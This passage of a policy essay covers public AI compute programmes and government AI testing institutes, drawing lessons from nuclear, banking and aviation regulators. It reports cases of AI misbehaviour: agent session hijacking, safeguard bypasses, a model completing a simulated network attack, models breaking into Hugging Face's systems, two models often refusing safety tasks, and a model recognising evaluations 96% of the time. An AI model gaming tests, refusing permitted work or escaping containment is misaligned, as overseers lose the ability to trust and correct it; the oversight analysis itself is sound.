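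Researchers elsewhere needed a way to reach the centres, so in 1986 the NSF opened a network, NSFNET. It used TCP/IP, an open set of rules that any university's network could adopt. Traffic soon overwhelmed the first links, and in 1988 the NSF replaced them with ones more than 25 times as fast. NSFNET was the backbone of the American internet until commercial carriers took over in 1995. In 1993 the Illinois centre released Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular. Several of the centre's programmers left to build Netscape's browser.

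The network and the browser probably did more for the economy than any calculation run on the Crays, though nobody bought the Crays to get either. These two results are a good argument for paying skilled people to work on shared public equipment. They are weaker evidence on whether a new AI cluster will be worth the money, because the internet already exists.

The machines aged quickly. San Diego started with a Cray that could do just under a billion calculations a second, and about four years later it installed one roughly three times as fast. By 1999, Apple was advertising a desktop computer that could sustain a billion calculations a second. Princeton's centre had bought from ETA Systems. ETA's parent company closed it in 1989, and the NSF then stopped funding the centre. The skills lasted longer than the machines, and the San Diego centre now leads NAIRR's operations centre, according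 to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

### Safety research, competition and expertise

Independent safety research is the most convincing use of public compute, because much of it doesn't need a huge machine. Testing a finished model takes far less computing than training one, and Davies and Vipra's interviews suggested that most researchers and start-ups mainly need small clusters. Northeastern University runs an NSF-funded service that lets outside researchers examine the inner workings of large open models on a supercomputer at the Illinois centre. Swiss universities used a public supercomputer to train Apertus, a model released in 2025, and documented its training data and methods, which few companies do. Apertus was well behind the best commercial models, but researchers can use it to study how training data shapes a model's behaviour in ways that a closed model doesn't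 allow.

More computing does not give outsiders access to the weights of closed models, which are often the models people most want to examine. Safety work also competes with other uses for public compute. NAIRR's goals include better interpretability and security, but AI safety was not among the six priority areas in the British call, which ranged from fusion energy to medical research. The UK government does promise its AI Security Institute, which tests models for the state, a dedicated share of AIRR (*UK Compute Roadmap*, 2025). No programme appears to publish how much of its computing time goes to safety or evaluation.

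Some safety researchers get donated computing instead. Britain's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control, launched with an offer of up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits (UK government). Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (UK AI Security Institute). A researcher who relies on such gifts might hesitate to publish something that embarrasses the donors, a problem that a publicly owned machine avoids.

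The argument about competition starts from a real problem, the concentration of computing, data and cloud services in a few companies, which CIGI's *AI, Innovation and the Public Good* (2025) describes as a bottleneck for everyone else. Public compute can help a start-up get past the early stages. For example, Britain gave Cosine, a London company that makes AI coding models, 500,000 GPU hours and secured an option to take part in its next funding round (Tarre, 2026, *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push*). Those hours are worth about $1 million, whereas a single training run at California's threshold costs about $140 million. Cosine can use them to train a specialised model, but not to match OpenAI across the full range of tasks.

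Britain's option to invest in Cosine also addresses what Davies and Vipra call value capture, the risk that the public pays and private owners keep the gains. They found in 2024 that few programmes asked for equity or a share of profits. The option at least gives taxpayers a chance to invest if Cosine does well.

A state that runs a large computer learns how to buy chips, schedule jobs and keep a cluster secure. These skills would help officials check a company's account of its own computing, but judging whether a model is dangerous takes different skills. A state that hands out vouchers for cloud computing learns less about the hardware because the cloud company buys and runs it.

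There is little evidence on results. The NSF counts more than 800 projects supported by the NAIRR pilot, but that count doesn't show what the projects discovered or which would have happened anyway. The British cloud pilot could produce better evidence, since it asks applicants what difference the support would make and also surveys unsuccessful applicants. If officials have to choose among equally good applicants by lottery, comparing winners with losers would give a fair estimate of the effect, although 20 projects is a small sample.

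### The same suppliers, and machines that age

Critics object that public compute sends more money to the companies whose dominance it is supposed to reduce. Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell and HPE are all partners in AIRR. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to get chips for the gigafactories (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform). Open Future points out that the tender lets the largest global cloud companies be major customers of the gigafactories, and that the services they run there may fall outside the EU's sovereignty conditions.

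Governments reply that there are few other chips to buy, and that they can at least spread their orders among suppliers. Britain has bought from Intel, Nvidia and AMD, and it plans to reserve part of AIRR for new kinds of hardware. The objection seems weakest for machines the state owns, because officials decide who uses them for as long as they run. It is stronger for vouchers, which pay the cloud companies and leave the state with nothing once the credits run out. It also applies to the gigafactories, because private owners must fill most of the capacity and the customers with the most money may well be American.

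The other common objection is that public machines are out of date by the time they open. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (Epoch AI). Britain's plan to expand AIRR twenty-fold in five years means doubling it every 14 months. If the plan succeeds, AIRR will have the equivalent of about 109,000 of Isambard-AI's chips in 2030, roughly what the largest private site had in September 2024.

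This matters a great deal for training models that rival the best, but much less for research that needs a few dozen chips, since an older chip can still run a test more slowly. Governments can also replace part of a system at a time or rent newer chips. In January 2026, Britain announced £36 million to make the Cambridge supercomputing centre six times as powerful (insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026)).

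Unsteady funding may do more harm than ageing chips. In 2024 Britain cancelled a national supercomputer expected to cost around £900 million, then in 2025 promised up to £750 million for one in Edinburgh. In July 2025 the government acknowledged that most of its public research systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months.

### Little hold over the largest developers

A state can attach conditions to the use of its own computers. Britain can pause a project's access to make room for urgent national needs, and it could require safety tests from anyone who trains a model on AIRR. But these conditions apply only to the people who use the machine. OpenAI and Anthropic do not need public computing the way biologists needed NIH grants, because they have far more than any public programme could offer them. NAIRR itself depends in part on OpenAI, which is one of its donors.

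Public compute has therefore changed what researchers and start-ups can attempt, but it probably hasn't changed how any frontier developer behaves. That could change if a European developer came to depend on a gigafactory for training. Even then, the private operator would control most of the capacity, and public buyers would have to write safety conditions into their contracts before the developer started training there.

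Officials learn a good deal about small companies from their applications for public compute. The British applications show what start-ups want to build and how much computing they think it takes. Large developers never apply, so officials learn about them only indirectly, when a researcher uses public computing time to test a model and publishes the result.

Vouchers can adapt to new hardware fastest. Britain opened and closed applications for its cloud pilot within a week in July 2026 and planned to start projects in August. A later round could pay for newer chips. The gigafactories have already taken a year and a half to get from announcement to the first deadline. Most of the EU money for expanding them depends on a budget that starts in 2028, which the EU has not yet adopted.

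## Government testing institutes and resident inspectors

Officials who run public computers learn little about the largest AI developers, who never apply to use them. A government can learn more by hiring its own experts to examine the models, a lever that relies on what Hood calls organisation. Britain and the United States both announced testing institutes in November 2023. Regulators in older industries went further, stationing staff inside nuclear plants and banks, or letting an aircraft maker's employees do much of the government's checking.

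### Two institutes without legal powers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British science department. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory. CAISI has had three names. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the latest, but most people still use CAISI.

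| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About £66 million | $10 million to $15 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Much smaller |
| Top pay | About £145,000 in job advertisements | Just under $200,000 under the usual federal cap |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Developers with agreements | Include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Cohere | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI |
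| Tests | More than 30 frontier systems in its first two years | More than 40 assessments by May 2026 |
| What it publishes | Test results, research and its own testing software | Guidance, and recently assessments of Chinese models |

The two test counts aren't comparable, because CAISI may have assessed the same model more than once.

CAISI's budget is small and uncertain. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an appeal from members of Congress, puts its last allocation at $10 million. The think tank IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year for the work the administration has assigned it. At $250,000 per person for pay and overheads, $15 million would cover 60 people, with nothing left for computing. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because, FedScoop reports, he said nobody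 could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a House spending ceiling of $20 million was also an obstacle, and adds that even with more money CAISI might lack the authority to do its job.

CAISI evaluates American models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, but it is also supposed to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

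### What an agreement can and can't secure

Companies have given the testers more than the word "voluntary" might suggest. The five American developers agreed to supply models with few or no safeguards, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. Testing a model without safeguards shows what an attacker could do after getting past them, whereas a refusal to help with an attack shows only that the safeguards held. UK AISI also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications.

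These arrangements have led to some quick fixes. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which could operate a computer for its user. Combined with a known technique, the flaws let an attacker take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

The developer decides which model to share with testers, in what form and when. Google gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in March 2025, despite having promised at a 2023 summit to support testing before release. Agreements built around releases also do little about models that stay inside the company, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face's systems. And a tester that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to report its findings tactfully.

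The government can also stop a testing institute from publishing its findings. About a week after President Trump signed the June 2026 executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. Tillipman notes that testing continued internally. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible, on the grounds that it helps other developers of models and tests.

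The halt wasn't complete, as NIST has since listed a joint exercise with AISI and assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Security concerns may justify keeping some results on American models secret, but publishing mainly on foreign models leaves American buyers knowing less about the products they are most likely to use. Secrecy also removes a check on the testers, because outsiders can't criticise a method they haven't seen.

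### A cyberattack test and a sabotage test

In April 2026, AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's first Mythos model. One test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22. The next best model averaged 16 and never finished. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no defenders, so the result applies more to poorly defended companies than to well-defended ones. Still, officials learned from their own staff that a model could carry out a whole attack by itself.

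Propensity, or what a model tends to do when it has a choice, is harder to test. In another study published that month, AISI researchers had four models work as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. According to Nexairi Mentis's summary, the researchers found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused to do safety-related tasks. The models also couldn't reliably tell the simulation from real use, which made the result more believable.

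That reassurance may not last. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, officials can infer little from the result about how it will behave elsewhere.

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage its users' work, and their test catches such a model 80% of the time if the model doesn't recognise it. A clean result then reduces the 10% to about 2%. But if the model recognises the test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does, a clean result reduces the 10% only to 9.7%. Assuming it always behaves well is the worst case, because a model can suspect it is being tested and not change its behaviour. A bad result is still informative. Recognition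 is less of a problem for tests of ability, since a model would have to hide a skill deliberately.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation of incidents. Models' ability to recognize tests mostly undermines the audits. This gives testers a reason to want records of what models do in ordinary work inside the company, which a short visit before a release will not provide.

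### Nuclear inspectors with a desk at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in 1978 and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident the next year. Most sites have at least two inspectors. The plant must give them an office and let them in without notice, with the same access as its own employees. The inspectors read the control room's logs, attend the morning planning meeting, watch maintenance and walk around the plant looking for problems. The NRC moves them to another site after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

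Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. The inspectors probably contributed to the decline, but the industry also set up its own inspection body after Three Mile Island and trained its operators better, and nobody has separated these effects.

The programme's best-known failure was at Davis-Besse in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressure. Plant staff had photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid two years earlier. The NRC's inspector general found that the resident inspectors had access to a report containing the photograph but didn't recognise what it meant. The owner had also given the agency false information about its own inspections.

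In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by 31 December for a crack inspection, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the decision. So the inspectors lacked the necessary skill, and their superiors were unwilling to act on a danger that the agency's own engineers had identified.

### Sixty-five examiners and the London Whale

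The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan in 2012. That year one of the bank's trading teams in London, which included a trader nicknamed the London Whale, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The face value of the team's positions had tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

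A Senate investigation found many warning signs. The office responsible for the trades exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and the bank's routine reports to the OCC disclosed many of these breaches. In January the office adopted a new model that cut its reported value at risk by about half. The OCC didn't question the breaches or the new model. The bank also stopped sending some of the office's regular reports early that year, and the examiners didn't ask for them until newspapers had written about the trades in April.

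The OCC had already told the office in 2010 to document its investment decisions better, but the examiners didn't follow up after the office's head objected strongly. The Federal Reserve, which also supervised the bank, had recommended a full examination of the office but never carried it out.

The examiners had imperfect access, but they failed mainly because they were unwilling to act. They had the right to demand anything they were missing, and they could see that the office kept breaking its own limits. The public suffered little harm because JPMorgan still made a profit of $21 billion that year.

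### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated parts of aircraft certification to manufacturers' employees. Under a scheme that Boeing joined in 2009, the company itself managed the employees who acted for the government. An FAA office of around 45 people oversaw this unit of about 1,500.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically and relied on one sensor at a time. After test flights, Boeing increased how far each activation could move the tail's stabiliser from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and key FAA engineers didn't learn of the change. The FAA had by then delegated the software's safety assessment to Boeing. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

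The main failure was a lack of independence. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who did this work said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The lack of independence also limited the FAA's access, because the agency knew only what Boeing passed on. The FAA also lacked the willingness to act. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life, yet the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

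Delegation still has a serious defence. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself, and US airlines had an excellent safety record under delegation. Congress kept delegation in 2020 but required the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf, and made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with them.

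| Case | Access | Skill | Independence | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse | Good on site, but the owner gave false information | **Weak** | Good on site | **Weak at headquarters** |
| London Whale | Incomplete, and examiners didn't insist | Mixed | Formally good | **Weak** |
| 737 MAX | Weak, because Boeing controlled the information | Strong at Boeing, thinner at the FAA | **Weak** | Weak after the first crash |

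### Evaluators inside AI companies

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The two rival bills would leave testing to independent organisations (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The Act's sponsors published an outline on 19 November that promised strong oversight with due process (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and published a draft text in December.

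Resident inspectors would fix the worst gap in the present agreements. An evaluator with an employee's access could see a model months before release, read the logs of its ordinary work, and hear about an escape from a test environment on the day it happened. The company would also find it harder to show officials only the best version of the model.

JPMorgan's examiners had that sort of closeness, though, and it didn't help. Some of the evaluators' findings would need to trigger action automatically, so that nobody needs the courage to object. For example, if a model broke out of its test environment, the law could require a report to the Commerce Secretary within a day and stop further tests of that kind until officials replied. A false alarm might delay the company by a few days, which is a serious delay in this industry, but that seems acceptable if the list of triggers is short.

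Rotating evaluators between AI companies would be harder than rotating inspectors between nuclear plants. A seven-year posting is far too long in AI, and an evaluator who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic after two years would know a competitor's secrets. Officials could move evaluators to a central laboratory between postings, but this would require more staff. Even without them, ten evaluators at each of six companies would cost $24 million a year, at $400,000 each for salary, overheads and secure equipment. That is more than the House's ceiling for the whole of CAISI.

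### Auditors the companies pay

Private auditors would spare the government much of that expense. Each of the six companies in the September accord has to hire one by 31 December. Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

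That condition doesn't address the more likely problem that an auditor who finds too much may lose next year's contract. No one has shown that Boeing's employees got a bonus for each approval, but they knew their jobs depended on Boeing.

The best evidence on this comes from an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less.

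A model's tendency to deceive is much harder to recheck than pollution, but assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund would work just as well for AI. Developers could still pay for the audits, just as nuclear plants pay fees that cover most of the NRC's budget without choosing their inspectors. Some public experts would still have to recheck the auditors' work.

### Hiring experts and keeping them

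Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Leading developers can pay experienced researchers several times the usual federal maximum, much of it in shares. AISI has responded partly by adding a technical allowance to the civil service salary. In its advertisements for the most senior researchers, the allowance made up more than half of the £145,000 total pay. That is well below what the companies pay, but AISI has attracted people who care about the work, including its chief technology officer, who came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist, who came from Google DeepMind.

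Federal jobs pay less, and hiring for them is slow. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* attributes the delays to rigid ranking rules and interview quotas. Congress could make an exception, as it did in 1989 when it let bank regulators set their own pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that a much larger CAISI would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus at least $155 million to set up. That would be a large increase for CAISI but small compared with the $30.9 billion in chip factory grants.

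Institute staff can also leave to work for AI developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. This isn't improper, and former officials can make companies more careful, but an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer may hesitate to annoy it. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI would be sensible, though each extra month would deter some of the people the government most wants to hire.

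Security clearances further limit who can be hired. An American top-secret clearance generally requires citizenship, which many AI researchers in the United States don't have. In 2025 it was also taking around eight months, far longer than the 13 days by which the government's whole review delayed the release of GPT-5.6. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, while the NSA controls the classified benchmark, so the staff who know a developer's models best may not be allowed to see the standard those models have to meet. The SAFE AI Act's main duties would start after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem, but officials could use much of it to hire and clear people if Congress provided the money at once.

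### What testers have changed so far

Government testing has changed what developers do in small, useful ways. OpenAI repaired its agent, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that companies use AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards. AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, but its experts needed ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. It is hard to tell how much of that improvement the companies would have made without AISI. Neither institute can stop a release, whereas the NRC can shut a reactor, so a resident inspector's complaint carries more weight than a tester's report.

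Testers are most useful as a source of information, and AISI's cyber results are the clearest example. But the information only helps if officials want it. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, yet the department didn't have to consult it before issuing the June export order against Anthropic.

The institutes can write a new test without waiting for a legislature, and UK AISI released more of its testing software in June 2026 so that others could build on it. But tests become less useful over time, because models come to score highly on old ones and increasingly detect that new ones are tests. The institutes therefore have to keep rebuilding their methods, with staff whom the companies also want to hire.
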